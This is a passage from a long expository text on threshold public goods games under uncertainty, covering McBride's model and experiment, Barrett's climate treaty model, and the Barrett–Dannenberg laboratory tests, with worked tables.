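Only the first condition applies if everybody contributes, and only the second applies if nobody does. With a known threshold of three, f(3) is 1 and every other probability is 0, so the conditions give the two equilibria of the basic game, one with three contributors and one with none.

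The table shows the equilibrium for five players who each face a cost of 1, when every threshold in the range is equally likely. If there are several equilibria, it shows the one with the most contributors.

| Benefit to each player | Threshold exactly 3 | Threshold 2 to 4 | Threshold 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 contributors | 4 contributors | 5 contributors |
| 3 | 3 contributors | 4 contributors | 0 contributors |
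| 2 | 3 contributors | 0 contributors | 0 contributors |

With a benefit of 6, the cost-value ratio is one sixth. If the threshold is known to be three, a fourth contribution is useless. If the threshold can be two, three or four, the fourth contribution has a one-in-three chance of being needed. When the range widens to 1 to 5, a fifth contribution has a one-in-five chance. Both chances are greater than one in six, so a fourth player contributes under the first range and a fifth joins under the wider one.

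With a benefit of 3, a player needs at least a one-in-three chance of being pivotal to contribute. If the threshold ranges from 2 to 4, the chance is exactly one in three, so contributors are indifferent. Following McBride, the table counts them as contributing. If the threshold ranges from 1 to 5, the chance falls to one in five and no one contributes.

As uncertainty widens, the original three contributors' chance of being pivotal falls from 1 to one third and then to one fifth, but they keep contributing because the smaller chance is still enough to make it worthwhile. McBride argues that wider uncertainty raises contributions by making people more likely to be pivotal when the good is valuable, but this is true only of the players who would otherwise have stayed out.

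At the widest range, a contribution has a one-in-five chance of being pivotal whatever the other players do, so nobody has to guess how many others will contribute. If the benefit is 6, contributing is always the better choice, which solves the coordination problem by removing the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. If the benefit is 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because withholding is always better even though each player would gain 2 if all five contributed.

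### The fatter tail

The argument also works when some thresholds are more likely than others, if the curve f(x) has a single peak. When some but not all players contribute in equilibrium, the curve is on or above the horizontal line c/v at C, the number of contributors, and on or below it at C + 1. Such an equilibrium therefore lies where the curve falls through the line, and a curve with one peak can do that only once. In an equilibrium where everybody contributes, the curve may still be above the line at n.

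A mean-preserving spread usually lowers the curve's peak and fattens its tails. If the line is low enough, the curve now falls below it further to the right, so more people contribute. If the line is above the new peak, the curve never reaches it, and nobody contributes.

Suppose again that there are five players and that the threshold is two, three or four. In the narrower distribution, these values have probabilities of 15, 70 and 15 per cent. In the wider one, they have probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. The average threshold is three in both.

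| Cost-value ratio | Contributors, narrower distribution | Contributors, wider distribution |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.15 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 3 | 0 |
| above 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

More uncertainty raises contributions only in the second row, where the fourth contribution is worth making at a 25 per cent chance of being pivotal but not at 15 per cent. In the fourth row, it eliminates contributions that people would have made under the narrower distribution. In the other three rows, contributions stay the same because the extra probability on high and low thresholds doesn't change anyone's best choice.

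McBride's proof relies on the fact that a mean-preserving spread must make the right-hand tail fatter. Such a spread can never reduce the average amount by which the threshold exceeds a given level, counting zero when the threshold is at or below that level. If the level is one below the highest threshold to which the two distributions give different probabilities, the averages can differ only because of that threshold, since the distributions agree about everything higher. The wider distribution must therefore give that threshold a higher probability. If the cost-value ratio is low enough for the equilibrium to lie in that part of the tail, the wider distribution supports at least as many contributors.

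The proof assumes that the highest possible threshold is no greater than the number of players. Otherwise a spread could move probability to thresholds the group cannot reach, where it gives nobody a reason to contribute. McBride points out that the result can still hold without this assumption if enough probability moves to high thresholds that the group can reach. To show that contributions fall when the cost-value ratio is high, he must also assume that the narrower distribution has the higher peak.

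As uncertainty grows, contributions can therefore rise at first and then collapse. In the 2006 article, McBride describes the relationship as non-monotonic for both contributions and welfare.

### Contributions and welfare

An example with ten players, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 8 shows the whole pattern. The average threshold is always five, and each value in the range is equally likely. A player contributes if the chance of being pivotal is at least 0.125. The last column gives the ten players' total payoff in the best equilibrium.

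| Possible thresholds | Probability of each | Contributors | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 5 | 1 | 5 | 75 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.333 | 6 | 74 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.2 | 7 | 73 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.143 | 8 | 72 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 |

Up to the fourth row, contributions rise while welfare falls. The group always gets the good, as it would if the threshold were known, but it needs enough contributors to meet the highest possible threshold. Eight people contribute, although the average threshold is five.

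The cutoff is eight equally likely thresholds, because v/c is 8. Adding a ninth reduces contributions from what would have been nine to none. As with gifts of money, the group would still gain from full provision, since nine contributors would bring total payoffs to 71. But each contribution returns only 0.89 to the person who pays 1. A similar collapse is central to Barrett's later model of climate treaties.

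Contributions can also rise while the chance of success falls. Suppose five players, who each gain 6 if the group succeeds, know that the threshold is four. Four contribute and the group always succeeds. If the threshold can instead be anything from two to six, all five contribute, because each has a one-in-five chance of being pivotal. But five contributions are not enough when the threshold is six, so the group now fails one time in five. The sum of payoffs falls from 26 to 19.

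More uncertainty sometimes makes the group better off. In the example with probabilities of 15, 70 and 15 per cent, suppose the benefit is 5, so the cost-value ratio is 0.2. Three people contribute, the group succeeds 85 per cent of the time and the total payoff is 18.25. When the probabilities change to 25, 50 and 25 per cent, a fourth person contributes, the group always succeeds and the total payoff is 21. A fourth contribution would have made the group better off in the first case too, but no individual would have gained by making it.

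McBride gives a condition for such missed opportunities. In a distribution with one peak, the best equilibrium in which players don't randomise has too few contributors whenever

c/(nv) < f(C + 1) < c/v.

The group would then gain more from the next contribution than it costs, but the person who would make it would gain less than it costs. Wider uncertainty can help if it raises f(C + 1) above c/v. With a known threshold, f(C + 1) is zero, which is why Palfrey and Rosenthal could always find an efficient equilibrium.

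McBride suggests that a group may prefer not to investigate the threshold if the findings would reduce contributions, and that a leader who knows more than the others may keep quiet for the same reason. In the examples above, partial information can reduce contributions, but players who learned the threshold exactly could provide the good without contributing more than necessary, if they managed to coordinate.

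### Random choices and risk aversion

If the players cannot agree on who will contribute, they may instead all contribute with the same probability p. A player's chance of being pivotal is then an average of the binomial probabilities for each possible threshold. With five players and thresholds of 2 to 4, it comes to

q = [1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴] / 3.

As in the basic game, the stable random equilibrium lies where q falls through c/v as p rises. With a benefit of 6, the expected number of contributors is 3.9 when the threshold is exactly 3, 4.2 when it ranges from 2 to 4, and 5 when it ranges from 1 to 5. With a benefit of 3, the expected number is 3.1 when the threshold is exactly 3 but drops to zero when it ranges from 2 to 4. McBride found that the fatter-tail argument generally carries over, although a spread in the threshold doesn't always produce a simple spread in the chance of being pivotal.

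Randomising usually wastes contributions, but it can leave the group better off than the best equilibrium in which no one randomises. In McBride's example, five players have a 54 per cent chance that one contribution is enough, and thresholds of two, three, four and five each have a chance of between 10 and 13 per cent. The cost-value ratio is 0.14, so without randomising, one player contributes and the other four do not. If all five instead contribute about half of the time, the group succeeds just over 70 per cent of the time, and the sum of payoffs rises from about 18 to about 23 times the cost of a contribution.

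Risk aversion can raise or lower contributions. McBride notes that risk-averse players worry more about lost causes, which leave them with a loss, and less about redundancy, which only reduces their gain. Whether they contribute more than other people therefore depends on which of the two they think is more likely.

In the ten-player case with thresholds of 1 to 9, suppose each player starts with 1. If nine contribute, each contributor ends up with 8 for certain. A contributor who withdrew would have 9 with a probability of eight ninths and 1 otherwise, an average of about 8.1. A player who cares only about the average withdraws, which is why contributions collapse. But a player who values wealth by its square root, a common way to model moderate risk aversion, prefers the certain 8, so nine players contributing is again an equilibrium. No one contributing is also an equilibrium, because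 a lone contributor would give up a certain 1 for a one-in-nine chance of 8.

*Playing it Safe* (2023) identifies games in which greater risk aversion never weakens the case for contributing, whatever people believe about each other. In one, people who vote for a proposal pay for it only if it passes. In another, a single whistleblower is enough to start an investigation. Nobody in either game can give something up and still see the effort fail. In McBride's game, this happens when contributions fall short of the threshold, so risk-averse players who expect few others to contribute have an additional reason to hold back.

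### The experiment

McBride tested the prediction in 14 sessions with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each session had 25 or 30 students and, with one exception, lasted 30 rounds. In every round, a computer sorted the students into new groups of five and gave each student a token to keep or spend. If the number of tokens spent in a group reached a threshold, everyone in the group received a benefit of 3 or 6 tokens. The students knew the range from which the computer drew the threshold, and that each value was equally likely.

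Before deciding, each student also stated how likely it was that none, one, two, three or all four of the others would spend. More accurate answers earned more money. In seven sessions, the range changed after round 15, which let McBride compare the same people under two degrees of uncertainty. McBride used the benefit of 3 in only one session because he had a limited budget and regarded the predicted increase as the less intuitive result.

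The table compares the two kinds of equilibrium with the average number of contributors per group, counted from the eighth round under each range.

| Benefit | Possible thresholds | Best equilibrium | Random equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | exactly 3 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 6 | exactly 3 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.43 |
| 6 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.45 |
| 6 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.56 |

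Average contributions moved in the predicted directions, but only slightly. The theory predicted that wide uncertainty would eliminate contributions when the benefit was lower, but they fell by only about 14 per cent. It also predicted that wide uncertainty would raise the number of contributors from three to five when the benefit was higher, but the average rose by only 0.13.

McBride calls the evidence moderate at best. None of the differences is significant at the usual 5 per cent level on a two-sided test. The test also treats every decision as independent, although each student made many, so the differences are even less certain than they appear. The sessions varied much more than the averages in the table. With a benefit of 6 and thresholds of 1 to 5, one session averaged 2.88 contributors per group and another 3.96.

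In the seven sessions where the range changed, contributions moved as predicted in four and the opposite way in three. Chance alone would produce four or more correct predictions half of the time. All three failures were among the four sessions that had a benefit of 6 and used the range from 1 to 5 as the comparison, where the predicted increase was largest. Contributions moved as predicted in both sessions that compared a known threshold with the range from 2 to 4, and in the one session with the lower benefit.

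### Do people respond to being pivotal?

The students' stated beliefs help explain this pattern. McBride combined them with the threshold range to calculate each student's implied chance of being pivotal. If the threshold is known to be three, this is the probability the student assigned to exactly two others spending. The beliefs appear to be meaningful, since a student's average expectation moved toward the previous round's result about 75 per cent of the time.

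About 65 per cent of decisions fitted the pivotal rule. That is a weak result, since spending the token in every round would have fitted the rule 83 per cent of the time. Students spent the token in about 70 per cent of cases where the rule favoured spending it and about 59 per cent of cases where the rule favoured keeping it.

Students responded to the size of the chance, but much more gradually than the rule requires. The probability that a student would spend rose from a little under one half, when the implied chance was far below the cost-value ratio, to about three quarters, when it was far above. There was no sudden change where the two were equal.

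Wide uncertainty lowered contributions to the more valuable good in three sessions, which can be explained if people contribute gradually more as they feel more likely to be pivotal. With thresholds of 1 to 5, the chance of being pivotal is always one in five, which is enough to justify contributing under the pivotal rule when the benefit is 6. But students who knew that the threshold was three often put the chance that exactly two others would contribute above one in five. They therefore felt more likely to be pivotal than under wide uncertainty, so a gradual response should lead to higher contributions when the threshold is known. McBride concludes that uncertainty may raise contributions only when there isn't much of it, even if the good is very valuable.

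The students also differed from each other. A statistical model that let general willingness to contribute vary by student predicted over 80 per cent of decisions. In work McBride describes as preliminary, another model that estimated risk aversion and a bias toward cooperation predicted about 90 per cent. Some of this improvement is to be expected, since a model with more adjustable parameters usually fits the same data better. Students were also less wary of making redundant contributions than of contributing to lost causes, which could reflect risk aversion or a wish to see the group succeed.

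Voting experiments give similar results. A team that needs more votes than its opponents also faces an uncertain threshold, because nobody knows how many votes the other side will cast. In *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, Duffy and Tavits (2008) had two teams of ten students compete for 20 rounds. A vote cost 18 cents, and each member of the winning team received a dollar. Before each round, students stated the chance that their own decision would determine the winner.

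Average turnout was close to the theoretical prediction, but individual choices again fitted the pivotal rule poorly. Students certain of being pivotal were more than twice as likely to vote as those who saw no chance of it. But many who put their chance above 18 per cent didn't vote, and many who put it well below that did. Students consistently overestimated how often they would be pivotal, and experience only partly corrected this.

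Duffy and Tavits asked participants directly about being pivotal. McBride had avoided this because the question might lead people to think they should base their decision on the answer. With his approach, however, the decision may shape the belief instead of the other way round, because someone who has already decided to contribute may assume that others will too. Neither experiment can fully establish that feeling pivotal causes people to contribute.

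A more direct test is to tell people whether they are pivotal. Gee, Kiyawat and colleagues (2024) did this in *Pivotal or popular*, using a laboratory experiment in which enough donations would trigger a matching gift to charity. They separately varied whether a person's donation was needed to reach the threshold and how many others had donated. People whose donation was needed were more than twice as likely to give, a difference of about 30 percentage points, while the number of other donors had no effect.

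This is stronger evidence that being pivotal matters, but Gee and colleagues found no meaningful effect in two field experiments. In one, they asked alumni for donations and told them how close their group was to its threshold. People outside the laboratory may not feel pivotal when they are told that a gift is still missing, because somebody else could supply it.

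## Approaching catastrophes: Barrett's treaty model, 2011 to 2013

In McBride's experiment, groups that reached the threshold won a prize. People can also contribute to avoid a loss, as countries do when they cut emissions to prevent dangerous climate change. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) turned that problem into a six-player game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. Players could not get their contributions back or talk to each other.

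If everyone gives €2 a round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each has a 10 per cent chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. Both outcomes are equilibria, because a player who gives nothing while the other five give €100 in total expects only €4, and a player who gives when nobody else does cannot raise €120 alone. Although the players knew the threshold and had much to gain from reaching it, only five of the ten groups succeeded.

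According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reused the design, the original experiment also had versions with a 50 or 10 per cent chance of loss. These are weaker tests of cooperation because players who give nothing expect to keep €20 at 50 per cent, the same as if they had all paid their share, and €36 at 10 per cent.

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University who studies environmental treaties, thought the five groups had failed mainly because the players could not communicate. Countries can, and they can also sign a treaty. He presented a model of such treaties in April 2011 and published it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013). The paper begins by adding a treaty to a simplified version of the six-player game, in which each player contributes once and can give any amount.

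Under the treaty, each player contributes €20. A player who refuses to join will still pay up to €36 to reach the target, because failure would leave them with only €4 on average. The other five can therefore cut their contributions to €16.80 each, or €84 in total, and leave the outsider to pay the remaining €36. The members then keep €23.20 each, while the outsider keeps €4 instead of the €20 they would keep by joining, so nobody wants to leave.

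This result depends on the members committing before the outsider decides. Barrett justifies this order by noting that countries are free not to join a treaty, but international law binds them if they do. If the outsider could commit first to paying nothing, the other five would do better to give €24 each than to miss the target, and the outsider would keep all €40.

### A known threshold for catastrophe

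In the full model, N countries choose how much to cut their emissions. Economists call such cuts abatement. A country that abates q, when all countries together abate Q, receives

bQ − cq²/2,

and loses a further X if Q is below the threshold T. Each unit of abatement by anyone brings every country a benefit of b by slowing gradual climate change. The cost rises with the square of a country's own abatement, so its next unit costs cq. The loss X is the harm that a catastrophe would do to that country.

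Barrett's main example has 20 countries, with b and c both equal to 1 and a threshold of 600. Without a risk of catastrophe, the countries would face the usual prisoner's dilemma of climate policy. Each country acting alone would abate 1 unit, where its own marginal benefit equals its marginal cost, for a total of 20. Acting together, they would count the benefit to all 20 countries and abate 20 units each, for a total of 400.

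Reaching 600 takes 30 units from each country and gives each a payoff of 600 − 450 = 150. The countries could instead settle for 400 and accept the catastrophe, which would give each 200 − X. The group should therefore avoid the catastrophe if X is at least 50.

A single country makes a different comparison. If the other 19 abate 30 units each, it can do the same and get 150, or abate only 1 unit and get 570.5 − X. Avoiding the catastrophe is an equilibrium only if X is at least 420.5. The general conditions are:

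- the group gains from meeting the threshold if X ≥ (c/2)(T/N − bN/c)²;
- meeting it is an equilibrium if X ≥ (c/2)(T/N − b/c)².

Between 50 and 420.5, avoiding the catastrophe is a prisoner's dilemma. At 420.5 or above, it is a coordination game.

If abatement only prevented the catastrophe, b would be zero and the two conditions would be the same. The prisoner's dilemma arises only because abatement also slows gradual climate change. When b rises from 0 to 1, the loss that justifies action by the group falls from 450 to 50, while the loss needed for coordination falls only to 420.5. Barrett attributes the dilemma to the extra benefit giving countries more reason to deviate, but it gives them slightly less, since the loss needed for coordination falls.

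### A treaty that enforces itself

Suppose the catastrophe would cost each country 1,000. A country outside the treaty would abate up to 45.7 units if necessary to avoid this loss. If one country left, the other 19 could therefore reduce their abatement from 30 units each to 29.2 and rely on the outsider to abate the rest. The outsider would have to abate more than the members, whereas leaving a treaty usually allows a country to abate less. Its payoff would fall from 150 to −445.

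Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing if no country wants to leave or join and neither the members nor the outsiders want to change what they do. He proves that whenever avoiding the catastrophe is an equilibrium, a self-enforcing treaty that includes every country can prevent the catastrophe. The members need no sanctions because the threat of catastrophe deters them from doing too little.

Treaties achieve much less in the prisoner's dilemma region. The other countries can keep a member from leaving only by threatening to let the catastrophe happen, and they must be willing to carry out the threat. With a threshold of 600, the region covers losses from 50 to 420.5, and Barrett finds none for which this works. With a threshold of 4,000, the region covers losses from 16,200 to 19,800.5, but a treaty can avoid the catastrophe only if the loss is between 16,361.5 and 16,371.5. Otherwise, the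 best self-enforcing treaty has three members, which abate 3 units each while the other countries abate 1 each. This raises total abatement from 20 to 26 units.

### Uncertainty about the loss

Even if countries know the threshold, they may not know how bad a catastrophe would be. Losing the Greenland ice sheet, for example, might raise sea levels by 2 to 7 metres and take from 300 to more than 1,000 years. The economic harm would also depend on how much weight people give to losses in the distant future.

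This impact uncertainty makes no difference in Barrett's model. Countries care only about their average payoff, so they act as if the loss were certain to equal its average. If X is equally likely to be 500 or 1,500, they act as if it were 1,000. They would do the same if it were equally likely to be 100 or 1,900, even though a loss known to be 100 would be too small to make them coordinate. Abatement slightly below the threshold still brings on the whole catastrophe, whatever its size. Milinski and colleagues' game already includes this kind of uncertainty, since players who miss the target may or may not lose their money.

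The result holds only for a given average loss. New evidence that the worst outcomes are more likely would raise that average and could move countries from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game. Risk-averse countries would also give extra weight to those outcomes. The result further requires a finite average loss, which some distributions do not have.

### Why an uncertain threshold is different

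An uncertain threshold removes the sharp penalty for doing slightly too little. In lecture slides also titled *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) shows this with a ten-player game that he and Astrid Dannenberg had used in an experiment. Each player has £31 and can provide up to ten windmills at 10p each and up to ten air-capture machines at £1 each. Each windmill or machine earns every player 5p. If the group provides too few, each player loses £15.

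Suppose that everyone plans to provide 15 machines, for a total of 150, and one player considers providing only 14.

| Threshold | Player provides 15 | Player provides 14 |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | £32.50 | £18.45 |
| anywhere from 100 to 200 | £25.00 | £25.80 |

In both cases, a player who withholds the machine saves £1 and loses its 5p benefit. If the threshold is known, withholding it also brings on the catastrophe, which costs the player another £15. If the threshold is uncertain, withholding it raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which costs the player only 15p on average.

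The group would do best to provide all 200 machines, which would eliminate the risk and leave each player with £30. But a player who withheld one air-capture machine would save £1 and lose only 20p, while each of the other nine would also lose 20p, so no player would provide one. Without those machines, the group can provide at most 100, too few to reduce the risk at all. Each windmill then returns only 5p to the player who pays 10p for it, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to provide nothing and end up with £16.

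The same comparison runs through the climate model. If F(Q) is the probability that the threshold is no higher than Q, a country expects

bQ − cq²/2 − X[1 − F(Q)].

Its best choice of q satisfies

b − cq + X·f(Q) = 0,

where the density f(Q) is the slope of F, as in Nitzan and Romano's model. If all countries choose together, the condition becomes

bN − cq + XN·f(Q) = 0.

The cost of the next unit, cq, is the same in both equations, but the group counts its benefits N times. (These equations can have more than one solution, so the payoffs at each have to be compared.)

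Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost each of 20 countries 1,000, but the threshold now follows a bell curve with an average of 600 and a standard deviation of 50. Even at the peak of the curve, one more unit of abatement lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 0.8 percentage points. That reduction is worth 8 to the country that pays for it, and slower climate change is worth another 1, but the unit costs 30 when every country is already abating 30 units. The only equilibrium is therefore a total of 20 units, the same as if there were no danger, and the catastrophe is almost certain.

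For all 20 countries together, the same unit is worth about 180. They would do best to abate about 708 units in total, which would leave a 1.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they knew the threshold was 600, they would stop there. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore raises the total that is best for the group, but leads individual countries to abate far less.

With less uncertainty, some coordination is still possible. If the standard deviation is 10, abating a total of about 608 is also an equilibrium, with a 22 per cent chance of catastrophe. The group would do best to abate about 629, which would reduce the chance to 0.2 per cent. The better equilibrium no longer exists once the standard deviation exceeds about 14.

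Uncertainty about the threshold may help to explain the record of climate talks. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, countries recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2 °C. At Durban two years later, they noted "with grave concern" that their pledges fell well short of this goal. But the ordinary prisoner's dilemma of gradual climate change would produce the same shortfall, so the shortfall is not specific evidence for the effect of an uncertain threshold.

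Barrett jokes that countries could solve the problem by building a machine to cause a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a set concentration. The economist Thomas Schelling told him of a similar idea from fifty years earlier, when people speculated that too many nuclear explosions might set off a flash that would destroy all life on Earth. Schelling recalled that, if scientists could establish the limit, it seemed a great idea to detonate enough weapons to come close to it, because nobody would then dare to use another.

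### Fat tails

A distribution has fat tails if extreme values, though still unlikely, are much more likely than they would be under a bell curve. If the threshold's distribution has fat tails, even a country that abates very little has some chance of determining whether a catastrophe occurs. Barrett finds that this hardly changes what countries do.

A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has much fatter tails than a bell curve with the same centre and scale. Using it in the 20-country example raises the best total for the group only from about 708 to 723. The equilibrium total barely rises, from 20 to 20.07, because the extra density so far from the centre is worth almost nothing to a single country.

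Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, had argued that fat tails could make the expected benefit of cutting emissions infinite, which would justify any cost. This happens under the conditions of what he called the dismal theorem, where the probability of ever larger catastrophes falls more slowly than the harm from them grows.

Part of the difference is what each economist is uncertain about. In Weitzman's analysis, fat tails mean that nobody can bound the damages narrowly enough. Barrett applies fat tails to the location of the threshold and keeps the average loss finite. He also assumes that each additional loss matters as much as the last, whereas in the dismal theorem the harm grows without limit as people approach having nothing left.

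Barrett then considers what would happen if Weitzman's assumptions were right. If cutting emissions brought an infinite expected benefit, every country would do all it could, even if no other country helped and most of the benefit went to others. There would then be no collective action problem. But Kenneth Arrow objected that the assumptions imply an individual life has infinite value, contrary to how people behave. Nordhaus (2010) says the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Even if the average loss is finite, fat-tailed damages can greatly increase it, and in Barrett's model a larger average loss makes coordination easier.

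### How wide is too wide?

Barrett uses a uniform distribution to estimate how much uncertainty countries can tolerate. This distribution favours coordination because, as with gifts of money, it may give countries a reason to go up to the upper limit, Qmax.

If all countries abate enough to reach Qmax, each abates Qmax/N. By abating one unit less, a country would save about cQmax/N. It would lose b and also raise its expected loss from catastrophe by X divided by the width of the range. Eliminating the risk can therefore be an equilibrium only if

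X ≥ (cQmax/N − b)(Qmax − Qmin).

When the threshold lies between 590 and 610, each country must abate 30.5 units, and the condition requires X to be at least 29.5 × 20 = 590. A country could also reduce its abatement much further, to 1 unit. Since the others abate 579.5 units in total, this would make the catastrophe certain and give the country 580 − X, compared with 144.9 if it abated its full share. That is unattractive whenever X is at least 435, so the minimum for X remains 590.

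Barrett's published table gives 8,703 instead. The table below shows the smallest loss per country that meets each condition. The values are recalculated from his payoff function, with his figures in brackets where they differ.

| | Exactly 600 | 590–610 | 550–650 | 500–700 | 450–750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group gains from reducing the risk | – | 55 (38) | 78 (75) | 100 | 75 |
| Group does best to eliminate the risk | 50 | 55 | 78 | 150 (113) | 263 (153) |
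| Reducing the risk is an equilibrium | – | 585 (565) | 2,718 (2,364) | 4,923 (4,728) | 6,615 (6,323) |
| Eliminating the risk is an equilibrium | 421 | 590 (8,703) | 3,150 (9,923) | 6,800 (11,560) | 10,950 (13,323) |

The printed figures in the last row equal the formula for a known threshold at Qmax, multiplied by the number of countries. They cannot be right, because they approach 8,410 instead of 420.5 as the range narrows to a single value. They also fail a direct check. If the loss is 1,000 and the range is 590 to 610, a country that abates one unit less saves about 30 but loses 51, so it will keep abating even though the loss is far below 8,703.

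The errors in the other rows are smaller. For the two widest ranges, Barrett compares eliminating the risk with ignoring it, but the group may do better to reduce it only partly. With a range of 450 to 750 and a loss of 200, eliminating the risk gives each country 47, while abating 667 in total gives each country 56. For the two narrower ranges, partial reduction is never the group's best choice, so the first two rows should be the same. In the third row, Barrett's formula checks that countries are better off reducing the risk than ignoring it, but not that each would refuse to withdraw. (The printed 2,364 also differs from the 2,620 that the formula gives.)

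Barrett's general conclusion still holds. The wider the range of possible thresholds, the larger the loss from catastrophe must be for countries to coordinate on avoiding it. This loss rises much faster than the loss that would justify action by the group. It is about eight times as large when the threshold is known, and about 40 times as large when the threshold could be anywhere from 550 to 650.

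The corrected figures don't support his claim that even a tight range makes coordination dramatically harder. For the range 590 to 610, he gives a ratio of 158, but the correct ratio is about 11. For ranges less than about 15 units wide, the loss needed for coordination barely changes, rising from 420.5 to about 431.

### Why Barrett and McBride agree

*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) describes both McBride's and Barrett's results in its introduction. The results can look contradictory, since McBride found that more uncertainty raises contributions when the good is valuable enough, while Barrett found that uncertainty about a very damaging catastrophe normally makes cooperation collapse.

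Yet both models use the pivotal rule, under which people compare their own cost with their own stake multiplied by the chance of being pivotal. In Barrett's model, a country abates another unit if X·f(Q), its stake times the chance that the unit is pivotal, is at least cq − b, the unit's cost minus the country's own benefit from slower climate change.

Barrett's model also produces McBride's pattern if the range of possible thresholds is narrow enough. The table shows total abatement in the best equilibrium for 20 countries that would each lose 1,000.

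| Possible thresholds | Total abatement |
|---|---|
| exactly 600 | 600 |
| 590 to 610 | 610 |
| 585 to 615 | 615 |
| 580 to 620 | 20 |

As the range of possible thresholds widens, abatement first rises because countries insure against a higher threshold. It collapses when the range is wider than about 33.5, because eliminating the risk is then no longer an equilibrium. Most of Barrett's examples lie beyond that width, whereas many of McBride's lie short of it.

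When the threshold is uncertain, the loss required for coordination depends partly on the number of countries. In an example where each country's share of a mid-range threshold is 30 units and the range extends about 8 per cent to either side of that threshold, whatever the size of the group, a known threshold requires a loss of 420.5 per country for any number of countries. With an uncertain threshold, the required loss per country is about 790 for five countries, 1,575 for ten and 3,150 for 20. In a larger group, each country's abatement covers a smaller part of the range, so it is less likely to determine whether the group reaches the threshold.

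Coordination also depends on whether players can contribute part of their share. McBride's players must contribute fully or not at all, but a country in Barrett's model can drop just its last and most expensive units of abatement, which saves it the most money for each increase in risk. If the 20 countries facing a range of 550 to 650 had to choose between their full share and the 1 unit they would abate anyway, a loss of 1,575 would be enough for coordination, half the loss required when they can choose any amount.

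Barrett describes a case in which the prospect of an uncertain catastrophe raises abatement and brings countries closer to what would be best for the group. This requires a large loss, little uncertainty about the threshold and few countries. He judges that climate change does not meet these conditions, but the numbers in his examples are illustrative, so the model cannot show how far climate change is from meeting them.

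## Testing the collapse of cooperation, 2012 to 2014

Barrett's equations predict that countries will avoid a catastrophe if they know its threshold precisely enough, and that they will do nothing if the range of possible thresholds is too wide. He and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in two laboratory experiments. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) compared the effects of uncertainty about the threshold and uncertainty about the loss. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) measured how uncertain the threshold must be for cooperation to fail.

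### The game

Both experiments used the ten-player game from Barrett's lecture slides, but replaced windmills with cheap poker chips, air-capture machines with expensive ones, and pounds with euros. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive chips at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05, and each player lost €15 if the group missed the threshold. Players could spend only €11 of their €31, so that nobody could end up owing money.

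The table shows what each player receives, including the €20, when the threshold is known to be 150.

| Each player buys | Group total | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | €16.00 |
| 10 cheap chips | 100 | €20.00 |
| 10 cheap and 5 expensive chips | 150 | €32.50 |
| 10 cheap and 10 expensive chips | 200 | €30.00 |

The cheap chips alone never reach the threshold, but they still benefit the group, because each costs €0.10 and pays out €0.50 in total.

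Before buying any chips, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips of their own. Everyone saw all the proposals and pledges, but none were binding. The players could not communicate in any other way. They then chose how many chips to buy without seeing one another's choices.

The players were students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They played five practice rounds, each with a different group, and then one round for money. The instructions did not mention climate change. When the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a volunteer spun a computerised wheel to set its value after everyone had bought their chips. Players had already spent 15 minutes trying out the wheel, so they could see that every value in the range was equally likely.

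### Uncertain losses and uncertain thresholds

The 2012 experiment had 400 participants, with ten groups in each of four versions. The table gives averages per group.

| Threshold and loss | Total proposed | Total pledged | Total bought | Lowest and highest group | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150; €15 | 151.9 | 147 | 150.9 | 136–159 | 8 of 10 |
| 150; €10 to €20 | 149.1 | 144 | 155.5 | 152–161 | 10 of 10 |
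| 100 to 200; €15 | 166.3 | 158 | 77.2 | 55–107 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200; €10 to €20 | 167.0 | 155 | 79.9 | 44–120 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 18 of the 20 groups reached it. In each of the two groups that failed, one player bought far fewer chips than they had pledged.

When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of the 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four each had a chance of between 7 and 20 per cent, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

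Uncertainty about the loss had no significant effect, as Barrett had predicted. But this was an easy test, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, gave players reason to reach the threshold. If the threshold is known and everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who buys none saves €6 and forgoes €0.75 in payments from those chips, so any loss above €5.25 makes buying them worthwhile. The experiment did not test Barrett's stronger claim, that players will act on the average loss even if some of the possible losses are too small to make them coordinate.

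The high success rate with a known threshold fits Barrett's view that half of Milinski and colleagues' groups had failed because they could not communicate, but does not prove it, because every group in the new experiment played with announcements. Success was also cheaper in the new experiment, where a fair share cost each player €6 out of €31, compared with €20 out of €40 in the earlier game.

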